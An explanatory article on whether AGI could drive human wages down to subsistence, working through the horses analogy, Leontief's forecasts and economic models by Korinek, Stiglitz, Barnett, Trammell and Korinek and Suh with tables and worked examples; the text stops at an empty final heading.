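# Could human wages fall to subsistence under AI? The horses analogy and models of wage collapse

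## What does the fate of working horses tell us about human wages?

Horses did most of the pulling on American farms until the 1930s, and by 1960 tractors did nearly all of it. Economists have argued for more than forty years over whether machines could displace human workers in the same way. The prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined here as a technology that can do every task a human worker can do, has revived the argument. In March 2026 the journalist Annie Lowrey asked readers of The Atlantic, "Are you coal, or are you a horse?" DeLong (2026) took up the question in *The Vibe-Horsing Coal-&-Steam Revolution of the 1700s*, remarking that the steam engine made coal barons rich and horse breeders poor. If workers are like horses, their work could come to be worth less than it costs to keep them alive.

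In a competitive market the wage equals the marginal product of labour, the extra output from one more unit of labour. An employer who paid more would lose money on the last worker hired, and one who paid less would lose the worker to a rival. The real wage is the quantity of goods the wage can buy, so it rises if prices fall while pay stays the same. The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers. For a single sector, FRED's *Business Sector* (2026), a page of official American statistics, defines it as labour compensation divided by the value of output.

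The subsistence wage buys only what a person needs to stay alive. Nobody has an exact figure for it, but one rough measure is the international extreme poverty line, which rose in June 2025 from $2.15 to $3 per person per day, adjusted for price differences between countries, according to the World Bank's *Further strengthening how we measure global poverty*. Our World in Data's *Share of population living in extreme poverty* (2026) still used $3 this September. The line is the median of the national poverty lines of low-income countries, so it reflects what very poor countries count as basic needs. A worker who pays rent in a rich country, or who feeds children, needs much more.

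These terms distinguish three outcomes that popular accounts treat as one. First, the labour share can fall while wages rise: if output triples and labour's share halves, total pay still rises by half. Albrecht (2026), in *You are not a horse*, also criticises the popular argument for treating a shrinking share as a shrinking demand for labour. Second, wages can fall but stay far above subsistence. Third, wages can fall too low to live on, and only this outcome would match what happened to the horses.

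### Leontief's comparison

In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, Wassily Leontief (1979) divided a constant harvest by the falling number of horses on farms. Output per horse, measured this way, rises every year even as tractors make each horse less worth keeping. Rising output per worker likewise doesn't prove that wages are safe, because it is an average, and wages depend on how much one more worker adds to output.

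Leontief's forecast in that article concerned jobs more than pay. Until the mid-1940s, Americans had taken part of the gain from machinery as free time, and the working week in manufacturing fell from 67 hours in 1870 to 42. It was still 41.8 hours in 1977, and Leontief expected technological unemployment to enter a "virulent involuntary phase". He thought a drastic general wage cut would delay the adoption of labour-saving machines, but only for a time. He wanted shorter hours, together with income policies to maintain family incomes. He added that "human beings are not horses", since people can reason and vote.

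Three years later, he went further in *The Distribution of Work and Income* (1982), an essay for Scientific American. He argued that machines had until then replaced muscle, but computers were now taking over the functions of the nervous system. Labour had always been the principal factor of production, but he saw reasons to believe that it "will not retain this status in the future" (reprinted by the blog Conversable Economist). He imagined Adam and Eve back in Eden, with every good provided and no work to do. Nobody would earn a wage, and "everyone would starve in Paradise" until somebody devised new income policies.

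In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*, Leontief (1983) predicted that the human role in production would shrink as the role of farm horses had, "to the point where they were all replaced by tractors". He told Time, in *The New Economy*, that "Human workers will go the way of the horse". A former French finance minister replied that people can adjust, "unless they're asses".

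In a short newsletter piece from April 1983, which Conversable Economist also quotes, Leontief wrote that a farmer could not postpone the switch to tractors by cutting his horses' oats. This extends his forecast about jobs to wages. If pay can fall freely, there is usually some wage at which an employer will still hire a worker, so competition from machines lowers pay rather than causing unemployment. But a horse needs a minimum ration to work at all, and so does a person. If the wage that would keep everyone employed is too low to provide that ration, cutting pay saves no jobs.

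### What happened to the horses

For most of the industrial age, a forecast of the horse's decline would have been wrong. *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, an online essay from 2025, collects examples from England. From about 1750, canals let one horse pull 50 times the load it could draw on a road. Cheaper transport brought so much more freight that total demand for horses held steady or grew, although some observers had concluded that transport would need far fewer. Railways did displace the coaches that competed with them directly. Between Liverpool and Manchester, the number of coaches fell from 29 a day in early 1830 to one in 1833. But goods and passengers still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

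The same happened in America, where the number of horses and mules grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, according to *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (Brynjolfsson and McAfee, 2015). DeLong's line about steam and horse breeders is therefore too hasty. As long as their rival was steam, horses belonged with coal in Lowrey's question.

The internal combustion engine was different because it could eventually do nearly everything a working horse did. According to CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Innovation, incentives, and technology*, American farms had around 25 million horses and mules and practically no tractors in 1910. In 1960 they had about three million animals and nearly five million tractors, each of which had replaced about five animals.

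Even so, the change took decades. Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*, put the peak of the farm herd at 26.7 million in 1918 and followed the tractor's spread through the farm censuses:

| Year | Farms with a tractor | Tractors' share of farm pulling power |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 3.6% | 10.8% |
| 1930 | 13.5% | 40.0% |
| 1940 | 23.1% | 64.8% |
| 1950 | 46.9% | 87.7% |
| 1959–60 | 72.3% | 96.6% |

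Part of the delay was technical. Early tractors could plough but could not work between rows of growing crops until the Farmall arrived in 1924, and they were poor at hauling until manufacturers fitted rubber tyres in the 1930s. Falling prices explain much of the rest. The real price of a grown horse fell by more than half between 1915 and 1925, and feed also became cheaper. By pushing down these prices, the tractor made horses more competitive for a while.

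Olmstead and Rhode also found that only the stock of animals declined slowly. Breeders compared the price of a grown horse with the cost of raising one, and stopped breeding when that ratio dropped. From the mid-1920s, except in the worst of the Depression, horses made up only 15 to 30 percent of new investment in farm power. In 1931 the Department of Agriculture estimated that farms were producing half the colts needed to maintain the herd. Most of the existing animals kept working into old age. If human labour went the same way, the shift would probably show up in firms' investment well before it showed up in the number of people at work.

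### Comparative advantage and the cost of hay

A standard answer to this is the law of comparative advantage. Even when one party is better at everything, the two produce more together if each does the work for which it gives up the least other output. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* quotes the economic historians Joel Mokyr, Chris Vickers and Nicolas Ziebarth, who wrote in 2015 that under this law most workers would still have useful tasks, however capable robots became. The essay then tests the law using the example of a farm.

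Suppose a horse can plough 1 acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton moved one mile), while a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The tractor is better at both, but the horse gives up only 5 ton-miles of hauling for each acre it ploughs and the tractor gives up 10, so the horse has the comparative advantage in ploughing. Suppose also that the farmer has three acres to plough each day and can sell any spare hauling. Working alone, the tractor ploughs for three-fifths of the day and hauls 20 ton-miles in the remaining time. If the horse ploughs one of the acres, the tractor can haul 30. The horse therefore adds 10 ton-miles, twice what it could have hauled itself.

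Whether the farmer keeps the horse depends on what those 10 ton-miles are worth. At 10 cents a ton-mile they bring in $1 a day, so a horse that costs 80 cents a day to keep is worth keeping. If tractors make transport cheaper and hauling rates drop to 7 cents, the same horse brings in 70 cents and is no longer worth keeping, even though its comparative advantage has not changed. The law of comparative advantage implies that the weaker party has something useful to do, and so a marginal product above zero, but that product may not cover upkeep, which for a horse is the subsistence wage. Once farmers can buy unlimited tractors, the daily cost of a tractor limits what a horse can earn per acre.

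Horses lost their work even though the price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, which reduced what a horse had to earn to cover its keep. When asked about this in the discussion under the essay, its author eventually pointed to the other costs of keeping a horse: the stable, the vet and the farmer's own time. Figures in Olmstead and Rhode support the point about the farmer's time. By official estimates, tractors in 1944 saved 940 million hours of field work a year compared with 1917–21, and another 760 million hours of looking after animals. Similarly, AI that made food and manufactured goods very cheap would lower the cost of subsistence for people. But to keep wages above that cost, the savings would have to extend to everything a person cannot do without, including housing, and keep pace with any fall in pay.

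### People can use tools

Unlike horses, people can take up new tools. When the tractor came, farmers used it to work more land in a day. They still make a living although the price of food has plunged, because each of them now produces so much more of it. People can also change trades. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 the tractor had cut the need for farm labour by about 1.7 million workers, who could look for jobs in town.

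This argument is good but has a weak spot. Horses did gain from tools for centuries, as people hitched them to better wagons and put them to work on canals. They stopped gaining when machines arrived that didn't need a horse to pull them. Similarly, the farmer's job on the tractor depended on the tractor needing a human driver, and AGI could by definition do the driving.

Leontief's own example of a farm that prospered from machines is also awkward for the argument. His 1982 essay described an Iowa family that had once worked 75 or 80 hours a week with a team of horses and now ran a fully mechanised farm. At the going hourly rate, the family's labour was probably worth little more than it had been fifty years earlier, and perhaps less. The family lived far better because it owned the machinery.

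Brynjolfsson and McAfee also note that people, unlike horses, want some services from other people, such as teaching, coaching and live performance, and that people can own capital, vote or revolt. They argued that people also had skills machines lacked, such as those a restaurant busboy uses to clear a table, but claimed this advantage only for "at least the next decade", which ended in 2025. Apart from the taste for human company, the remaining differences support people's incomes more than their wages.

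How much protection do tools give, then? The author of *Learning (more) from horse employment history* sketched a small model that makes the question precise. The economy produces output Y in two ways:

Y = Ah·L^a·Kh^(1−a) + Ar·Kr

In the first term L people work with tools and equipment Kh, and Ah measures how productive that combination is. In the second term, machines Kr produce the same output with nobody present, and Ar measures how productive they are. The exponent a is labour's share of what the first sector produces, conventionally about two-thirds. Owners of capital put it wherever it earns more, so in equilibrium a unit of capital earns the same in both places:

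(1−a)·Ah·(L/Kh)^a = Ar

When Ar rises, this equation can hold only if Kh falls relative to L, unless Ah rises as well. In other words, investors take equipment away from people because it earns more on its own. The wage is the marginal product of labour in the first sector, a·Ah·(Kh/L)^(1−a). Better tools push it up and having fewer of them pulls it down. Combining the two expressions gives the growth rate of the wage:

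wage growth = [growth of Ah − (1−a) × growth of Ar] / a

So the wage falls unless Ah grows at least (1−a) times as fast as Ar. With a at two-thirds, technology that helps people work must improve at least one-third as fast as technology that works alone. If Ah grows by 2 percent a year and Ar by 10 percent, equipment per worker shrinks by about 12 percent a year and the wage falls by about 2 percent a year, even though the tools keep improving.

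With other numbers, the three outcomes need not occur together. If Ah grows by 5 percent a year and Ar by 10, the wage rises by 2.5 percent a year while income from a constant stock of capital grows by at least 10 percent, so labour's share falls even though workers get richer. If wages fall by 2 percent a year, as in the earlier case, someone who starts on $120 a day would take more than 180 years to reach the $3 line. If Ar grew by 30 percent a year and Ah still by 2, it would take about 30 years.

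This toy model leaves out important things. Both sectors make the same good, so nobody in it will pay extra for a human teacher. It applies only once there is enough capital for some to run without people. Before then, workers use all the capital, and more investment raises their pay. The model also doesn't link Ah to Ar, although AI that speeds up research would presumably improve both. A pace of one-third is possible to keep up. For horses, the author guesses that the equivalent of Ah hardly changed between 1910 and 1960, which seems about right. Breeders had been producing heavier and stronger animals, according to Olmstead and Rhode, but the tractor improved much faster.

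### The decades after 1982

Leontief was wrong about unemployment. In 1982 he saw it rising from one business cycle to the next, and the American rate was above 10 percent from that September until the following June, but the upward trend then stopped. Conversable Economist notes that the rate was later 5.5 percent or lower for several periods, and criticizes the 1982 essay for saying very little about new industries and the jobs they bring. The median real wage did not collapse either, although *Learning (more) from horse employment history* notes that it has not risen much above its 1979 level.

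Leontief's prediction about distribution was more accurate. In *Technological Advance, Economic Growth, and the Distribution of Income* (1983), he expected automation to worsen the division of income, and inequality has grown since. The labour share of American nonfarm business output has also fallen, from 65 percent in the early 1950s (Indeed Hiring Lab) to 53.7 percent in the first quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (Quartz, 2026). In the wider business sector, it fell again in the second and third quarters (FRED). Technology may not be the only cause. A falling labour share is also the mildest of the three outcomes.

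How reassuring those forty years are depends on what kind of machine the computer was. For most of that time, computers needed a human operator, so in the model they raised Ah, much as canals did for horses. Brynjolfsson and McAfee point out that an optimist in the early 1900s could have dismissed worries about horses as a "lump of equine labor fallacy", the mistake of assuming there is a fixed amount of work for horses to do. The optimist could have cited sixty years of rising horse numbers as evidence.

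## Why might the cost of machines, not human fertility, set the wage?

American breeders raised fewer colts once a colt no longer repaid the cost of raising it. A smaller herd would normally have made each remaining horse more valuable, but farmers could use tractors instead. According to an old theory, human wages cannot stay below subsistence for long, because workers would become scarce and push wages back up. Economists who model AI have asked whether that theory still holds if machines can replace the missing workers.

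The theory comes from Malthus's *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798). When wages are above subsistence, people marry earlier and more of their children survive. The number of workers grows but the amount of farmland doesn't, so each extra worker adds less to the harvest and wages fall. When wages are below subsistence, couples put off marriage, more children die, and workers become scarce enough that employers have to pay more. In this theory, the floor under wages is what people need to survive.

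The economist Anton Korinek (2019), in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, wrote this as a simple rule. Population grows at its normal rate as long as income covers subsistence, and if income covers only part of it, the next generation is proportionally smaller. If normal growth is 2 percent and income is a tenth below subsistence, the population shrinks by about 8 percent. Rich countries have escaped this trap over the past two centuries. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, credit new capital and technology, which made workers more productive, and parents' choice to have fewer children. They add that nothing guarantees the escape will last.

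### Machines that earn only their upkeep

Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, treated people and machines alike, as things that do work and use up resources. "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity," he explained in the Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*. His simplest example has a single formula for output:

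Y = T^α·(Ah·Lh + Am·Lm)^(1−α)

Lh is the number of people and Lm the number of machines, while Ah and Am measure how much work each person and each machine does. T is a fixed factor such as land, whose owners receive the share α of output. The formula adds the work of people and machines together, so a machine that does ten people's work is a perfect replacement for ten people.

An extra machine adds (1−α)·T^α·Am / (Ah·Lh + Am·Lm)^α to output. This amount shrinks as machines multiply, since they all have to share the same land. Owners keep adding machines as long as one brings in more than its upkeep sm, which covers electricity, repairs and eventual replacement. They stop when it brings in exactly sm. A person's marginal product is always Ah/Am times that of a machine, so at that point

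human wage = sm·Ah/Am

Human subsistence, sh, does not appear in this formula. The wage is below sh whenever Am/sm is greater than Ah/sh, meaning a machine does more work per dollar of upkeep than a person.

Two cases with invented numbers show how wages can stay below subsistence despite Malthus's floor. Let subsistence be $3 a day, and let one machine do the work of ten people. If a machine costs $50 a day to keep, the formula gives a wage of $5, which people can live on. Malthus's mechanism still works here. If the population grew until the wage fell to $3, a machine would bring in only $30 a day and nobody would keep one. Now suppose upkeep falls to $10. The wage is $1, and a shrinking population doesn't raise it, because owners replace every ten missing workers with one more machine.

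Landowners receive the gains. When α is 0.3, each halving of upkeep makes it worthwhile to use about ten times as much total labour. The wage halves, while output and land rents rise fivefold.

Korinek's model assumes that machine owners only need to cover upkeep. Real investors also want a return on the purchase price, so they would stop building sooner and the wage would settle somewhat higher. Upkeep can also change. In *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI*, Byrnes (2025) describes how AGI both raises demand for chips, electricity and robots, by creating ever more profitable uses for them, and makes them cheaper to produce. While demand exceeds supply, owners can charge far more than upkeep for machine labour, and the people who compete with it can also earn more. The formula gives the wage once supply has caught up.

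In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson assumed that computer prices halve every two years. In his model, wages rise while computers do only a few jobs, much as horses gained from canals. Once machines can do any job, wages fall as fast as computer prices. At that pace, pay of $120 a day would drop to $3 in about eleven years. This is an extreme case because it assumes the whole cost of machine labour falls as fast as the price of computer hardware, and robots and power stations have never become cheaper nearly that fast.

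Korinek also stated a general result for an economy with many goods. If machines keep getting more productive, the marginal product of human labour and the human population both shrink towards zero, unless one of three conditions holds:

- People keep ownership of everything, including the machines and the fixed factors.
- Machines have no use for any of the fixed factors that go into human necessities.
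- Machines depend on some good that only human labour can produce.

In the one-good example, the wage is still sm·Ah/Am and falls as machines improve, but people who own the land also collect rent, which keeps them alive. Machines can then increase the number of people the economy can feed. With α at 0.3, this begins once a machine does about 1.4 times as much work per dollar of upkeep as a person does.

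### Capital can keep pace, but land can't

Korinek's example leaves out the buildings and equipment that labour works with. Korinek and Stiglitz include them in the formula Y = F(K, H + M), where K is traditional capital, H is human labour and M is machine labour. Doubling every input doubles output. When a firm adds one unit of machine labour, the machine's owner receives what it produces. But labour becomes more plentiful relative to capital, so the wage falls and the return on capital rises. Korinek and Stiglitz show that the loss to existing labour equals the gain to the owners of capital. For instance, if capital's share of income is one-third, doubling total labour with the same capital cuts the wage by about 21 percent and raises capital income by about 59 percent.

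The higher return attracts investment, and in the simplest case capital catches up. If machines multiply total labour a thousandfold and investors multiply capital a thousandfold too, each worker has as much equipment as before and the wage returns to its original level. Human workers' share of national income would be a thousandth of what it was, but they would be no poorer. Korinek and Stiglitz cite work by Andrew Berg and colleagues that suggests capital could take decades to catch up. They also note that wages could rise for a while if investors build up capital before the machines arrive.

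Investors cannot build more land. If production needs a factor in fixed supply, machines and people crowd onto it, its owners collect higher rents, and the real wage falls. As an illustration, suppose that capital always keeps pace with labour and that land receives a constant share of output. Better technology, which here raises all output in proportion, can offset the crowding:

| Land's share of output | Wage after a thousandfold rise in labour, as a share of its old level | Improvement in technology that cancels the fall | Yearly improvement needed if labour doubles every year |
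|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 71% | 1.4-fold | 3.5% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 2-fold | 7% |
| 0.3 | 13% | 8-fold | 23% |

Even in the bottom row, a worker in a rich country who started on $120 a day would still earn about $15, which is some way above subsistence. Total labour would have to grow about 220,000-fold, without any improvement in technology, for that wage to fall to $3.

Which row of the table is realistic depends on the share of output that goes to natural resources. In *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, the economist Philip Trammell notes that this share is relatively small today, and he considers the resulting downward pull on wages weak, at least near present conditions. But if land is hard to replace with other inputs, as Korinek and Stiglitz suppose in one of their cases, its share grows as those inputs multiply, and an economy that began in the top row would move down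 the table.

If wages fell below subsistence, few people might work for them. Pay too low to keep workers fit is no use to an employer, as with Leontief's oats, so Korinek and Stiglitz expect joblessness instead. In 1976, Stiglitz had described the same problem in developing countries. The people who did accept such wages would therefore mostly be those with something else to live on, such as savings, family or public support.

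The population might also decline without a famine. Korinek and Stiglitz expect that many people would decide they could not afford children, given the price of space and education. Machines would replace the missing workers, so the decline would not push wages back up.

### Barnett's argument and his odds

In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Barnett (2025) estimated roughly a 1 in 3 chance that human wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100.

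Barnett's short-run argument is that wages could crash if machine labour grows faster than the capital it has to work with, such as factories, roads and equipment. AGI is software, so the number of digital workers can grow as fast as the supply of hardware to run them. The world's computing capacity doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be a monumental job. Barnett is only half convinced by this argument, since AGI would also speed up construction and research. He finds it plausible that wages would hold up or rise for many years after AGI arrives.

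In the long run, Barnett expects technological progress to become too slow to keep wages up. Productivity growth of just 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so growth must slow at some point. Land and energy would then limit output while owners went on adding machines, and the wage would fall to the cost of running an AGI. Barnett thinks this cost would be lower than a person's. Even if its hardware were no more energy-efficient than a brain, an AGI would get more done with the same energy because it would never tire or lose concentration.

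A limit on technology that may lie thousands of years away is weak evidence about wages in 2125. But wages can fall even while technology improves, if it improves too slowly to make up for the crowding. If land's share were 0.3 and machine labour doubled every year, technology would have to improve by 23 percent a year to keep wages from falling, which no economy has ever sustained. If the share were 0.05, 3.5 percent would be enough, and AI researchers might well manage that. The odds over 100 years therefore depend more on how scarce land and energy become than on the ultimate limits of physics.

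Barnett guessed these odds rather than deriving them from a model. He made some allowance for regulation, customers who prefer human workers, and distrust of AI managers. The odds apply only to wages. Barnett is broadly optimistic about how people would live, because he expects investments, government support and charity to replace pay, though he doesn't rule out people losing their wealth to expropriation or revolution.

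Trammell's essay is much more cautious in tone but arrives at nearly the same conditions. In his basic model, full automation reliably lowers wages only if machines are close to perfect substitutes for people and doubling both labour and capital less than doubles output, as happens when land is scarce. Barnett replied that these were almost exactly the conditions in his own article.

Trammell also responds to the popular worry that nobody will pay a decent wage if a robot can do the same job for a kilowatt-hour of electricity. He argues that if nothing is in fixed supply, wages don't have to fall, because that kilowatt-hour has become very valuable and the owner of the power plant will charge accordingly.

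### Is AI capital or labour?

Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technological progress, objected that Barnett had put AI in the wrong place in the formula. In his view AI is a tool that people invest in, so it belongs with capital, and more capital has raised wages throughout the industrial era. Power looms and cargo trains also replaced workers, but wages rose because most machines needed operators, people bought more goods as prices fell, and new industries appeared. Crawford likewise expects AI to move people into higher-level work. A programmer would lead a team of virtual programmers, and many more people could run a company.

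This is a fair description of AI that needs a person in charge. For AGI, though, the label is little help in predicting wages. Trammell counts robots as capital throughout, and wages in his examples can go either way. In one example, output is √(AK + BL), where K is capital, L is labour, and A and B measure how productive they are. Capital is a perfect substitute for labour, and returns to the two combined diminish. If investors add enough capital to quadruple the sum under the root, output doubles and the wage halves. In another example, output is (√(AK) + √(BL))². Capital still makes each worker somewhat more productive, and the wage rises without limit as capital accumulates. Crawford needs a reason to think that people and AI will stay complements, and the industrial record cannot provide one for a machine that needs no operator.

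More ordinary capital doesn't necessarily help wages either. *Wages under superintelligence*, a blog post on the same debate, considers an AI that gets more out of every piece of equipment than a person could. Equipment then earns a higher rent when the AI uses it, so people end up working with their bare hands however fast capital accumulates. This is the extreme case of the reallocation of tools in the horse essay's model.

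Byrnes (2025), in *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*, blames the disagreement on habit. He thinks many economists have one set of intuitions for labour and another for capital, and go wrong when they apply their intuitions about capital to something that can do everything a worker does. Oddly, Crawford ends up close to Barnett. He says that when AI is good enough to be the chief executive, people would live as owners and might not need wages at all. He thinks worrying about wages would be absurd by the time technology reaches its physical limits.

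Crawford also asks who would buy the output if people earned no wages. Korinek calls it a fallacy that an economy needs humans to provide demand, since machines consume goods too. Byrnes points to Jeff Bezos, who spends about $2 billion a year on rockets. An economy can run on that kind of spending as well as on films and cars.

### Would AI make living cheaper?

Another objection is that pay may fall in dollars, but prices would fall faster. In a comment on Byrnes's essay on economic thinking and AGI, one reader argued that manufactured goods could become so cheap that people would live in luxury by today's standards, except for housing. Byrnes basically agreed, provided that human ownership and the rule of law survive.

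Korinek's one-good example cannot test this, because wages and subsistence are both amounts of the same good. With several goods, the answer depends on what machines and people compete for. Suppose half of a $3 subsistence budget is spent on factory goods and half on food and shelter, which need land. If AI made the factory goods free without changing the cost of food and shelter, $1.50 would be enough to live on. If it also doubled the cost of food and shelter, subsistence would cost $3 again.

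Land prices could rise by much more than that. If a plot that feeds one person could instead power machines that do the work of 100 people, and half of what the machines earned went to pay for the hardware, the owner could still collect 50 people's wages in rent. No ordinary worker could pay that much for land to grow food. Barnett's own scenario is of this kind, with computers competing with crops for land. Housing could become a problem sooner. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that even if every input to production could be multiplied freely, richer people could still outbid workers for homes near city centres, leaving the workers with long commutes.

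They expect the early stages to be less harmful to people, because AI would at first mostly raise the price of things people hardly consume, such as silicon, while cheaper goods would benefit almost everyone. Competition for land and energy would come later and might stay mild for a long time. People use well under one percent of the solar energy that reaches the Earth, and AI could help capture more of the sun's energy, including in space. Machines that ran on these new supplies would leave farmland to people, so food could stay cheap even if wages fell a long way.

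## When do wages collapse in Korinek and Suh's scenarios?

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) modelled the years when machines can do some tasks but not others. In their simulations of AGI, wages rise at first and then fall by more than half before machines can do every task. The collapse ends when a worker earns only what a unit of capital earns, which may still be well above subsistence.

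### Many small tasks

Korinek and Suh divide work into tasks much smaller than those in a job description. Teaching economics, for instance, includes recalling theories, preparing slides, interpreting students' questions and reading their faces. They argue that a new job such as prompt engineering only recombines existing small tasks. Tasks differ in complexity, which Korinek and Suh prefer to measure by the computing capacity a machine needs to perform them. Adding numbers takes very little, while walking over rough ground takes a lot, even though people find it easy.

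As computers improve, machines can do more and more complex tasks. The share of tasks they can do at any time is Φ. Either capital or people can do those tasks, one unit of capital doing as much as one worker, and only people can do the rest. All the tasks are complements, so doing more of one makes up only partly for doing less of another. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well it does so. With σ at 0.5, the value Korinek and Suh use, output is

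Y = A / [Φ/k + (1−Φ)/ℓ]

Here k is the capital used on each automated task, ℓ is the labour used on each remaining task, and A is overall productivity. The formula works like the average speed of a journey, where one slow stretch limits the average no matter how fast the rest is.

Korinek and Suh set A at 0.5, labour L at 1, capital K at 4.6 and the automated share of tasks Φ at 0.608. They chose K and Φ so that workers start with 66 percent of income. Each automated task then gets k = 4.6/0.608, or about 7.6 units of capital, and each remaining task gets ℓ = 1/0.392, or about 2.6 units of labour. Labour is valuable because it is scarcer per task than capital. With σ at 0.5, the wage is (k/ℓ)², or about 8.8, times the return on capital. The wage is 1.40 and the return on capital is 0.16.

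Automation spreads the same capital over more tasks and crowds workers into fewer. Labour stays scarce as long as k is greater than ℓ, which means as long as

K/L > Φ/(1−Φ)

With capital at 4.6, this holds until machines can do 82 percent of tasks. Past that point, employers put some people back on tasks that machines can do. Output becomes A·(K + L), so an extra worker adds as much output as an extra unit of capital. Both earn A, or 0.50, which puts the wage 64 percent below its starting level.

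The threshold does not depend on σ. Workers lose their advantage once there are more than enough of them to do the tasks machines can't, however essential those tasks are. A lower σ, which makes tasks stronger complements, makes the fall in wages steeper. When Korinek and Suh set σ at 0.2 and capital at ten units per worker, the wage rose sharply until machines could do about 80 percent of tasks, and soon afterwards fell by about 85 percent.

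### Why wages rise before they fall

Automating a task has two effects on the wage. The task gets more input than people could give it, so output rises and the remaining human tasks become more valuable. But the people who used to do it now compete for the remaining tasks. Early on, there are many such tasks and the crowding is mild. Later there are few, and capital is spread so thinly that automating one more task adds little output. If capital stays at 4.6, the formula gives:

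| Share of tasks automated | Output | Wage | Return on capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| 40% | 1.27 | 1.15 | 0.02 |
| 58% (highest wage) | 1.99 | 1.42 | 0.13 |
| 61% (starting point) | 2.14 | 1.40 | 0.16 |
| 70% | 2.54 | 1.17 | 0.30 |
| 80% | 2.79 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| 82% or more | 2.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In this calibration the economy starts just past the peak. From there on, wages can grow only if investors add capital.

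Automation raises the return on capital, which gives households good reason to save. When machines do nearly everything, a unit of capital produces 0.50 a year and loses 0.10 to wear (δ). Households discount the future by 4 percent a year (ρ = 0.04), and their reluctance to put off spending is set at η = 2. Capital therefore grows in the long run at (0.50 − 0.10 − 0.04)/2, or 18 percent a year.

Labour stays scarce only if capital grows at least as fast as the share of tasks left to people shrinks. Wages therefore keep growing in the long run if that share shrinks by less than 18 percent a year. They grow fastest, also at 18 percent a year, when the share shrinks by 9 percent a year, halving about every eight years. Wages grow more slowly if automation is slower, because workers miss out on productivity gains, or if it is faster, because capital has trouble keeping up. If the share shrinks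 by more than 18 percent a year, the wage drops to 0.50 and stays there. Wages can therefore decline even if some tasks always remain for people, as Korinek notes in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024).

Between 9 and 18 percent, wages rise while the labour share shrinks. At 12 percent, wages grow by 12 percent a year and output by 18 percent. Korinek and Suh state in their proposition that the labour share approaches one in this range, but their own growth rates imply that it approaches zero.

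The 18 percent threshold also depends on very high saving. In the long run, households in the model invest 56 percent of output, compared with the 22 percent needed at the start to replace worn-out capital. If they invested 30 percent, the threshold would be only 5 percent a year. Korinek and Suh also assume that automation advances at the same pace whatever investors do. Acemoglu (2025) points out in *Capital and Wages* that the standard result that more capital raises wages depends on capital leaving the choice of technology unchanged. If plentiful capital encouraged firms to automate more, investment would protect wages less.

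### The four scenarios

Korinek and Suh simulated four scenarios. For the two that end in AGI, they took the dates from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, who estimated in May 2023 that AGI could arrive within 5 to 20 years.

| Scenario | Tasks left to people | Wages | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrink by 1% a year, never run out | Grow by about 2% a year | Grows by about 2% a year |
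| AGI in 20 years | None after 20 years | Grow slightly, then collapse before year 20 | Growth reaches 18% a year |
| AGI in 5 years | None after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years | Takes off sooner, with the same long-run growth |
| Burst of automation | Shrink fast at first, then slowly | Collapse early, start to recover around year 9 | Keeps growing as capital accumulates |

In the 20-year scenario, machines take over about two percentage points of all tasks each year. This is 5 percent of human tasks at the start, but more than 18 percent after about 14 years because fewer human tasks remain. In the five-year scenario, machines take over 20 percent of human tasks in the first year. The scenario with a burst of automation ends better for workers because a long tail of hard tasks remains unautomated, so labor becomes scarce again once investors have built enough capital.

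Growth of 18 percent a year would double output about every four years. By comparison, the "extreme change" scenario in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* has GDP 32 percent higher by 2030. The starting point of 0.608 is also less certain than its three decimal places suggest, because Korinek and Suh inferred it from the labour share instead of counting the tasks that machines can do. The years in the table are therefore illustrations, not forecasts.

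Wages could also dip without a general collapse. In one extension, a large batch of tasks suddenly becomes automatable, but the compute to run them does not yet exist. People keep doing these tasks while investors build compute, and their wages fall as more compute comes into use. Once compute has taken over the whole batch, further investment raises wages again.

In the scenarios so far, every worker earns the same wage. In another extension, workers differ in the most complex task they can do. Those who can do only tasks that machines can also do earn only as much as capital does, while a shrinking group at the top may earn more and more. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) describes a related possibility, in which human jobs disappear so fast that total labour income collapses even though average pay in the surviving jobs does not. Average pay could then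 be a misleading sign of how workers as a whole are doing.

### How close is a collapsed wage to subsistence?

Korinek and Suh's model contains no subsistence level. Its single household does all the work and owns all the capital, so the household gets richer while its wage collapses. Comparing the collapse with the poverty line requires applying the 64 percent fall to a real worker's pay.

A worker in a rich country who earns $120 a day would be left with about $43, or 14 times the $3 line. If that wage supported a household of four, each person would have about $11. A worker who started on $5 a day would end up with $1.80. To end up at the $3 line, a worker living alone would have to start on $8.40 a day, and the only earner in a household of four would have to start on about $34. Many workers outside the rich countries earn less than that.

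Applying the same percentage to a poor country assumes that its wages are low because its productivity, A, is low. If they are low because the country has little capital, its workers already earn closer to the return on capital, so their wages would fall less.

The 64 percent figure also depends on the calibration. Suppose workers started with 54 percent of income, close to this year's figure for American nonfarm business, and capital started with the same return of 0.16. The formulas then imply that machines already do 81 percent of tasks and that wages fall by 88 percent. The worker on $120 would end up with $14, or less than $4 each for a household of four.

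### Scarce resources and automated research

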